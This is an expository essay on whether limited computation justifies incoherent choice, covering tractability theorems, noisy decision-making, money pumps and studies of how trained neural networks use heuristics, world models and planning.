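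The shared version is twice as likely to pay, so an investor who considers each investment separately and prefers more income to less always chooses it. This investor receives 100 with probability 2/102 and otherwise nothing, so the objective's expected value is $\tfrac{2}{102} \times \sqrt{100} \approx 0.20$. Always choosing the own version yields 1 with probability 100/102, for an expected value of 0.98. The best plan, with one shared version and 99 own versions, has an expected value of 0.99. Bracketing therefore achieves about a fifth of the optimum with 100 investments, and only a fiftieth with 10,000.

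A coherent and tractable rule can treat some decisions jointly, but the dependencies between decisions must be so sparse that it always treats a large group of them separately. Camara builds the menu from that group. If the rule ranks no income above income for most decisions in the group, there is an even simpler menu from which it chooses nothing.

The rule that guarantees half is *greedy*. It takes the decisions in order and each time picks the option that most improves the objective given the choices so far, as if later decisions would add nothing. On the investment menu, it finds the best plan. It picks the shared version first because that adds $2/102$, while the own version adds $1/102$. A second shared version would add only $2(\sqrt2 - 1)/102$, or about $0.83/102$, so the rule picks the own version from then on.

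Greedy choice can still be suboptimal. Suppose the robot's job is indoors with probability 0.51 and outdoors with probability 0.49. The first compartment can hold an indoor or an outdoor tool, and the second can hold an indoor tool or something useless. The greedy rule puts the indoor tool in the first compartment. Nothing it can then put in the second helps, so the robot succeeds 51 per cent of the time. If it had put the outdoor tool in the first compartment and the indoor tool in the second, it would always succeed.

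The greedy kit is worth at least half as much as the best kit if the objective never falls as results improve and extra gains are worth less the more the agent already has. Suppose someone adds all the best kit's tools to the greedy kit. Each tool adds at most what it would have added when the greedy rule filled its compartment, and the tool the rule picked added at least that much. The additions therefore at most double the greedy kit's value, and the combined kit is at least as good as the best kit alone.

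However, the greedy rule violates the axioms only mildly. Camara observes that it acts like the limit of a series of utility functions that give each decision increasing priority over later ones. On this interpretation, it violates only continuity, the one condition for which Gustafsson found no full money pump. So the trilemma doesn't prove that a good tractable rule must be vulnerable to a money pump.

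Other good rules depart further from the axioms. For the robot's objective, a randomised method guarantees about 63 per cent of the optimum, but it can make different choices from the same menu. Another method runs the greedy rule and any coherent tractable rule, then takes the better result. The utility function that explains its choices changes with the menu, so it can choose kit A over kit B from one menu and B over A from another.

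This combined rule is the most relevant to bounded optima, which have the highest average score over the situations an agent meets. The trilemma is about the worst menu, which an agent may never face. But the combined rule does at least as well as the coherent rule on every product menu, and better on some, so its average can't be lower on any mix of product menus. It takes as long to run as both rules together. That still counts as tractable, but a machine with a fixed deadline may not have time for it.

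In *Tractable Choice*, a 2023 summary, Camara answers the objection that people aren't Turing machines, the abstract computers that the theorems describe. The results only require that people can't efficiently solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard. If someone could make the choices classed as intractable, we could use that person to solve all these problems.

The other objection is that a method that fails on a few strange menus may still be sensible. Camara agrees, citing an algorithm that solves 99 per cent of cases in a minute and takes a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and settle for something worse in the remaining cases. That procedure is tractable, but it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that we should change the definition of rationality. The full paper appeared at a conference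 in 2022, and Camara lists it as a working paper with an invitation to revise and resubmit it to the *Journal of Political Economy*.

### When noise makes cycles worthwhile

The trilemma needs many decisions. Noise can make incoherence worthwhile even in a choice between two options. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, model someone who compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each. For option A, the total after step $t$ is

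$$Y_A(t) = (1-\lambda)\,Y_A(t-1) + I_A(t) + \xi\,\zeta_A(t).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which earlier information fades, $I_A(t)$ is the new input, and $\zeta_A(t)$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The *late noise*, $\xi$, is the size of the errors that arise while the person adds up the values. Early noise arises before that, when the person perceives the values. At each step, the higher of the two values counts in full and the lower one is multiplied by $1-w$. Tsetsos and colleagues call this *selective integration*. When $w$ is zero, both values count in full.

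Suppose an employer compares job candidates with these scores:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

The candidates have equal totals, but A beats B on two of the three attributes, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If $w$ is one half and there is no noise or fading, A's total against B is $1 + 4 + 6 = 11$ and B's is $6 + 1 + 2 = 9$. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so the employer's preferences form a cycle.

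Halving the lower value loses information, but it also makes the difference between the totals larger, so errors in the adding up are less likely to reverse the result. Suppose one option's values average 100 and the other's 95, each with a standard deviation of 10. The person sees twelve pairs of values and nothing fades. The model then gives these approximate chances of choosing the better option:

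| | No late noise | Late noise of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both values count in full | 89% | 75% |
| The lower value counts half | 86% | 84% |

Selective integration slightly reduces accuracy when there is no late noise, but improves it by about nine percentage points when there is. In simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, the best value of $w$ rose as late noise increased and fell as early noise increased.

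Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying both inputs equally could work better than selective integration, if the amplification were strong enough to drown out the late noise. They assume that brains can't do this because stronger neural signals use more energy. Under that limit, a distortion that produces preference cycles can be better than adding up the values faithfully. An agent that could amplify its signals without using more energy would have no reason to distort them.

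Tsetsos and colleagues then tested whether people choose this way. In the first experiment, 28 participants watched two series of nine bars, shown in pairs for less than half a second each, and picked the series with the higher average. Some trials used three series with equal averages, arranged in a cycle like the candidates above. In the three comparisons, participants chose the series that won more of the pairs 61, 63 and 62 per cent of the time. The effect was similar in a second experiment that slowed the bars to one pair a second, so a shortage of time doesn't seem to be the cause.

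In another experiment, 21 participants each saw the same three options many times, so each person's choices could be tested for cycles. Eleven participants violated *weak stochastic transitivity* by a statistically significant margin. This condition requires that someone who usually picks A over B and B over C also usually picks A over C. Only three failed a test with a stricter standard for intransitivity, which allows for people whose preferences are always transitive but change at random from one trial to the next. Tsetsos and colleagues argue that the stricter test would miss real but moderate effects.

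In all four experiments, participants with more late noise also discounted the lower values more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. Both quantities come from fitting the model to the same choices, which could create a false correlation, but the same method found almost no correlation in simulated data where the two were unrelated. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* found a similar correlation in a later experiment. These results fit the idea that people adjust to their own noise, but a correlation across people can't show that the noise caused the discounting.

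The evidence that intransitive choice improves accuracy comes from simulation. In the trials that revealed the cycles, the options were equally good, so the participants lost nothing by choosing intransitively. Ordinary options rarely form such a cycle, which may be why a method that fails on options that do can still be a good one.

### What a record of choices can show

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that intractability is a problem for expected-utility theory even if people only have to act *as if* they maximised, as economists often say in its defence. If maximising is intractable, someone whose choices always match the maximum has solved an intractable problem, however they did it. Bossaerts and colleagues also doubt that anyone has complete preferences. Ten goods can form 1,024 bundles, and to have complete preferences a person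 would have to be able to compare any of the 523,776 pairs.

The argument is about choices from every possible menu, which nobody ever observes. *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2010) instead considers a finite set of purchases. It proves that if any utility function explains the purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise. Roughly, this means that the number of arithmetic steps grows only polynomially with the number of quantities involved, however large those quantities are. In this setting, limited computation therefore has no effects that anyone could detect from the data.

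For example, a year of receipts may fit a utility function that would take centuries to maximise. The theorem implies that the same receipts also fit a function the shopper could have maximised. Coherent purchases are therefore not evidence that the shopper solved a hard problem. The difficulty of maximising some utility functions also does not show that a compute-limited shopper's purchases must be incoherent.

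This is consistent with Camara's theorem, which is about risky choices and a rule that covers every menu. Camara shows that a tractable rule can be optimal on any finite collection of menus, because its program can store the answers as exceptions. Echenique and colleagues assume that some utility function explains the purchases. They don't show that a limited shopper's purchases will meet this condition, or that the easy function describes what the shopper cares about. An observer could fit an easy utility function to the purchases of someone who is trying and failing to maximise a hard one.

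### Who could profit from the incoherence?

Narrow bracketing can lead people to choose an option that is certain to leave them worse off than another. In a well-known 1981 example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people make two decisions. The first is between a sure gain of \$240 and a 25 per cent chance of \$1,000. The second is between a sure loss of \$750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing \$1,000. Most people take the sure gain and gamble on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning \$240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing \$760. The two options most people reject give a 25 per cent chance of winning \$250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing \$750, which is \$10 better in either case.

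Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved in 2009 that this problem is general. As Camara reports their result, anyone who brackets independent money gambles will choose a dominated combination from some menu, unless their aversion to risk has one special form. Yet a bracketing agent can satisfy all the expected-utility axioms, as long as income from each source counts as a separate good. A coherent agent can therefore still lose money if its utility function treats a dollar from one source differently from a dollar from another.

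A trader could easily profit from the person in Tversky and Kahneman's example. Suppose the person starts with the two options that most people reject, and one random draw settles both gambles, so that the \$1,000 prize comes up exactly when the \$1,000 loss doesn't. The trader offers to exchange each option separately for the more popular one. The person accepts both exchanges, and the trader gains \$10 whatever happens. The trader only has to consider the two decisions together, which a compute-limited agent could also learn to do with little compute.

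The robot with 30 compartments is harder to exploit. Suppose a supplier finds a better kit than the one the robot has packed, and offers to swap them for a fee. The robot can easily compare two kits, so it accepts if the improvement is worth more than the fee. This reverses its earlier choice, but the robot gains from the trade. The supplier has sold it the result of a search, and can't sell the old kit back at a profit. In the money pump, by contrast, the academic paid three times and ended up with the original contract. Finding the best kit is also as hard for the supplier as for the robot, unless the supplier has a faster computer or more time.

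Savage's bet on a remote digit of π shows that whether an agent can be exploited depends on what its opponent can compute. Suppose an agent can't compute the digit, gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth, and accepts bets at those odds. Some bets are certain to make the agent lose money, but only someone who can compute the digit knows which ones. Against anyone else, one tenth may be as good an estimate as any.

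Scott Garrabrant and colleagues turned this idea into a theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it receives more proofs. The probabilities act as prices in a market where traders can buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a statement is true. The algorithm guarantees that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. It follows that the probabilities become coherent in the limit, although they may be incoherent at any particular time.

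The guarantee puts no useful limit on how much a trader can win before the algorithm learns to resist it, or on how long this takes. The algorithm also uses far more computation than the traders it resists, since it has to simulate more and more of them and search for prices that none of them can beat. So the guarantee doesn't show that an agent can protect itself from exploiters that have the same resources it does, let alone by a deadline.

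Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to actions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends actions and predicts their rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every such hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommended actions earn the predicted rewards. This standard also concerns the long run, so an agent can make any finite number of bad choices first and still meet it.

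These theories require only that no efficient strategy can exploit an agent forever, rather than that nobody could ever exploit it. This standard is more reasonable for a limited agent, but it may not be enough if the agent has to trade with others that have much more compute.

### Coherent programs and incoherent acts

Another way to preserve coherence is to let an agent's utility depend on the computation it uses as well as on the outcome. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass do this for games in which each player chooses a program. Suppose the greedy rule gives the robot a kit that works for 90 per cent of jobs. A full search would raise this to 95 per cent, but would take so long that the robot would miss one job in ten. The robot would then succeed on only $0.9 \times 0.95$, or 85.5 per cent, of jobs, so it maximises its expected score by using the greedy rule.

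This is a good explanation if someone has independently measured the penalty for computation. If an observer can choose the penalty after seeing what the agent did, almost any behaviour fits. The adjustable limits in resource-rational analysis have the same problem.

Even with measured costs, this only makes the choice of program coherent. A bounded optimum ranks first among programs by expected utility. Each program's expected utility is a single number, so this ranking can't contain a cycle. But the program's own choices can form a cycle. With late noise of 15, for example, a designer should prefer the program that halves the lower value, because it picks the better option 84 per cent of the time instead of 75. Yet that program prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

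The designer's ranking can even take money pumps into account. Suppose a correct choice is worth £1, so that halving the lower value earns an extra 9p per ordinary decision. A trader who leads the program once round the cycle, charging 1p for each swap, takes 3p from it. The program is still the better one unless it meets more than three such traders for every ordinary decision. If it did, the designer could add a record of what the program has traded away and a rule against paying to get any of it back. But the record would use memory, so it would be worth adding only if it saved more than the same memory could earn elsewhere. The bounded optimum may therefore remain open to some losses because preventing them would cost more.

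This reasoning assumes a fixed set of environments, each with a known probability. But once the program is in use, traders can study it and design offers to exploit it, which makes the money pump more common. A designer who expects this has to evaluate each program against the traders it would attract. The best program might then need more consistent preferences than it would if the environments were fixed.

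## What trained networks have been found to do

A trained neural network is a limited agent, because it has a fixed number of parameters and does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs. Nobody has shown that any network of practical size is the bounded optimum for its hardware, though Russell and Subramanian showed this for their mail sorter within a small set of procedures. If a network uses heuristics, they may be the best use of its parameters, or training may have stopped before it found something better. Experiments that vary a network's size, its training or the variety of its tasks help most in distinguishing these explanations, because they show how the network's method changes as its limits change.

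Most of the networks below are *transformers*, the type of network used in most language models. A transformer processes a whole sequence in parallel through a fixed number of layers and predicts what comes next. It usually takes no actions in these experiments, so "world model" here means information about the process that produced the sequence.

### Storing the tasks or learning a rule

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of task (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). In one, the network sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. Training reuses the same $D$ urns, but the test may use a new one.

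A *memorising predictor* stores the proportions in all $D$ urns, works out which urn the draws probably came from, and predicts accordingly. A *generalising predictor* estimates the proportions from the draws alone. Suppose there are two training urns, one 80 per cent red and the other 20 per cent. After 60 reds in 100 draws, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.8, because the draws are far more likely to have come from the first urn. The generalising predictor gives 0.6, which is much better if the urn is new. But the memorising predictor is the unbounded optimum on the training urns, so it is surprising that a network trained only on those urns ever generalises.

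The transformers generalised when there were many urns. With an intermediate number, they generalised at first and switched to memorising as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both results by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. After $N$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

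$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the two predictors' complexities, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises, but the evidence for memorising grows with $N$ until the network switches. If $\alpha$ were one half, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed before the switch.

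The formula fitted well across 72 sets of results with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions. For the urns, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the networks' was 0.97. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted complexity penalty $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. This supports the view that limits force compression, since narrower networks were more likely to use a short general rule instead of a long list. But the penalty is fitted to the behaviour it explains, like the adjustable limits in some resource-rational analyses.

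*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a rival explanation in which storage plays no part. It studies another of the three tasks, linear regression, where the learner sees example inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input. The learner is kernel regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of fixed features and can't learn new ones. The memorising solution to this task is a sum of terms of increasing degree. The learner first picks up the simplest term, which predicts from the average of the training tasks, and then the terms of degree three, which estimate the current task from the examples and come close to the generalising solution. It learns the terms that pull its predictions towards particular training tasks later, so on this account a network that generalises is still partway through learning the memorising solution.

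Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks. They kept the number of tasks fixed and changed the set's kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur. Networks trained on ordinary random tasks generalised and then began to memorise. Reducing the kurtosis to 30 per cent of its usual value delayed memorising, and removing it entirely kept the network generalising throughout training. A network with fixed features trained on only four tasks was still generalising after a billion examples. Those four tasks amount to 12 numbers, so a lack of capacity to memorise them cannot explain why the network generalised.

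This weakens the storage explanation without refuting it, because a transformer can learn new features and may treat complexity differently. On both accounts, a network trained on a moderate number of tasks may hold a general rule only temporarily, so the effects of limited training can look like those of limited memory. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), another theoretical study, also derives the order of learning from the amount of data each solution needs. When documents come from $D$ topics and a vocabulary of $K$ words, the specialised solution requires estimating about $DK$ numbers, while the general one requires $K^2$, regardless of the number of topics. With 100 words and 1,000 topics, that is 100,000 numbers for the specialised solution and 10,000 for the general one.

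Researchers disagree about whether networks always end up memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, though their formula allows the switch to take arbitrarily long. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that the network never switches if the variety of data exceeds a critical level. The two solutions also become more alike as tasks are added. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), greater variety improved a kernel learner's performance on new tasks but made it less accurate on the training tasks.

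### Arithmetic by partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four language models and found that they add numbers neither by a single procedure, as children learn to do, nor by storing the answers. A network with billions of parameters might have room to store the answers to small sums, since there are only about half a million ways to add two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000.

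Researchers identified the components a language model uses for arithmetic by replacing each one's activity with its activity on a different arithmetic problem and measuring the effect on the answer. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each layer, were enough to produce the correct answers. Most of these neurons applied a simple rule. For "226 − 68", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Each rule raises the scores of many answers, and the model outputs 158 because its combined score is the highest.

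The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. The other rules still partly supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules relevant to a sum did much more damage than switching off the same number from irrelevant rules, which was also true in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

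This is good evidence for the heuristics view in a machine with plenty of storage and little time, because the network had to answer in a single pass. However, the models represented each number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama 3) as one symbol, so they had no access to its digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model which reads digits separately might use a different method. The reliance on heuristics may also result from training. In another model, Pythia, partial rules were already the main mechanism at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and later training mostly added to them. Pythia may have learned simple rules early and had too little pressure from later training to replace them. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, does learn a general algorithm.

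### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Orbits, unlike arithmetic, involve hidden state, because a planet's path depends on masses and velocities that a list of positions doesn't show directly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

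To test whether a trained network had learned Newton's mechanics, researchers trained it a little further to predict gravitational force, examined how it extrapolated, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them ignored distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a learner that had direct access to masses and positions.

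In a simpler test, an agent moves left, moves right or stays still on a row of up to five positions, and a network is given only the list of moves. The researchers gave the positions arbitrary labels and trained the network on a few examples. A network that tracks position should give the same label to any two lists that end at the same position, and often give different labels to lists that end at different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second, even though the moves it predicted were always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores fell as the researchers added positions.

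Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This is close to what Nayebi's argument predicts, since the training task scored only the next move. A transformer can also reread the whole game before each prediction, so it only needs to extract enough of the board for one move. An LSTM has to keep in memory whatever it will need later, which may be why it did better than the transformer on the row of positions, though not in Othello. These results are better evidence for partial models than for full ones, and they suggest that easy access to the past reduces the pressure to maintain a model.

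Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, which didn't indicate which intervals were neighbours. The network had learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the transformer received.

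| Positions visible | $R^2$ for recovering force | $R^2$ for recovering the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw two positions represented the force at each moment, as Newton's mechanics does, while the one that saw 100 represented the ellipse, as Kepler's laws do. Two successive positions are enough in principle to determine the whole orbit when the sun's pull and the time step are fixed, so limiting the network to two positions mainly affected which description was easy to read from it.

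This somewhat supports the view that a tight limit can favour a compact model of the dynamics. But the less restricted network predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The measurements show only that a simple formula can recover these quantities from the network's activity. Unlike the earlier study, they don't test whether either network would apply its model to a new problem.

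### Updating beliefs in parallel

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't follow a long history one step at a time. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) showed that it can often compute the right final state without simulating the steps that led to it. Suppose a lamp is off, and each press of a button switches it on or off. After a thousand presses, a network can work out whether the lamp is on by counting the presses together and checking whether the total is odd. The paper proved that similar shortcuts exist for a wide range of machines with finitely many states, and found that transformers trained with gradient descent learn them.

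Later work extended this idea from known states to beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained a small transformer on symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best predictor has to track the probability of each state. Exact Bayesian updating combines the symbols in sequence, but *attention*, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions, can only add up a contribution from each. The researchers derived the belief that attention should therefore produce for the state $S_d$ at position $d$, after symbols $z_1,\dots,z_d$:

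$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\bigl[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\bigr].$$

Each symbol contributes the change it would cause if the network had seen nothing else. Suppose the three states are equally likely and never change, and each produces its own symbol 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time. One symbol raises the probability of its state from 1/3 to 0.6. After three of the same symbol, Bayes's rule gives 0.93, but adding the three changes to 1/3 gives 1.13, which can't be a probability.

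The trained network's activity after the attention layer had the geometric structure that this formula predicts. The next layer turned this activity into a close match for the true beliefs. The limit on sequential computation therefore changed how the network computed the beliefs but didn't stop it from holding a model in memory. This favours the view that good prediction requires such a model, though this was an easy case. A belief about three states takes only two numbers, so memory wasn't scarce, and the network only had to predict the process, not control it.

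### Planning in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned to solve puzzles with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves and had no built-in world model. Before each move, it ran the same three layers three times.

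The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's activity at each square. Some predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, if at all, and others predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at once, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. Changing the activity that represented a route could steer the agent onto a different one.

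Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The network meets this definition, and this is the strongest evidence here that a limited network can learn to search. The finding fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that search is more likely in networks that reuse their layers and store intermediate results. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

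A bundle of heuristics could still explain part of this. The changes to the network's activity show that it uses its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates them comes mostly from examples of plans that improved. The network's memory also has the same layout as the grid, which makes plans easy to represent square by square. A network without that layout, or with time for only one pass, might solve the same puzzles another way or fail at them.

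### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

*Utility Engineering* (2025) collects language models' choices across many scenarios and tests whether a single utility function can explain them. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences. If this is right, it counts against the idea that a shortage of compute by itself makes preferences coherent.

But these are stated preferences, and a more capable model may just be better at parsing the questions or reproducing the rankings people express in its training text. As with any record of choices, a good fit doesn't show that the network stores the utility function or would act on it when its choices had consequences.

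Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to find the opposite, though they measure something else. They gave language models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into *bias*, the part that is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, the part that changes. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

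A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge questions and software repairs. The models were all from 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, but the pattern held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

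The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, but the results were noisy. Part of such a rise could occur because the models became more accurate. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, and we measure error by squared distance, the total error is $2(1-p)$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence equals $p$. A model that improves from 10 to 60 per cent accuracy on this question therefore becomes six times as incoherent by this measure. This effect can't explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts, because their accuracy was similar.

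Low error-incoherence doesn't imply coherent preferences either. The academic in the dean's office makes the same choices every time, so the choices have no variance, yet no utility function explains them. An agent can also have good reason to be inconsistent. In Singh and colleagues' example with two identical-looking states, the best rule without memory was to toss a coin at each step.

Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that steps repeatedly towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Both kinds of error, bias and variance, were lower in larger networks, but bias fell much faster. The researchers interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. On this reading, a limited network can have a consistent goal and still act erratically.

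Some of that erratic behaviour comes from a shortage of computation when the model runs. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers therefore leaves about 1/32 of the variance but takes 32 times as much computation. The model must also start from the same point each time, which an agent can't do once it has taken an action it can't reverse.
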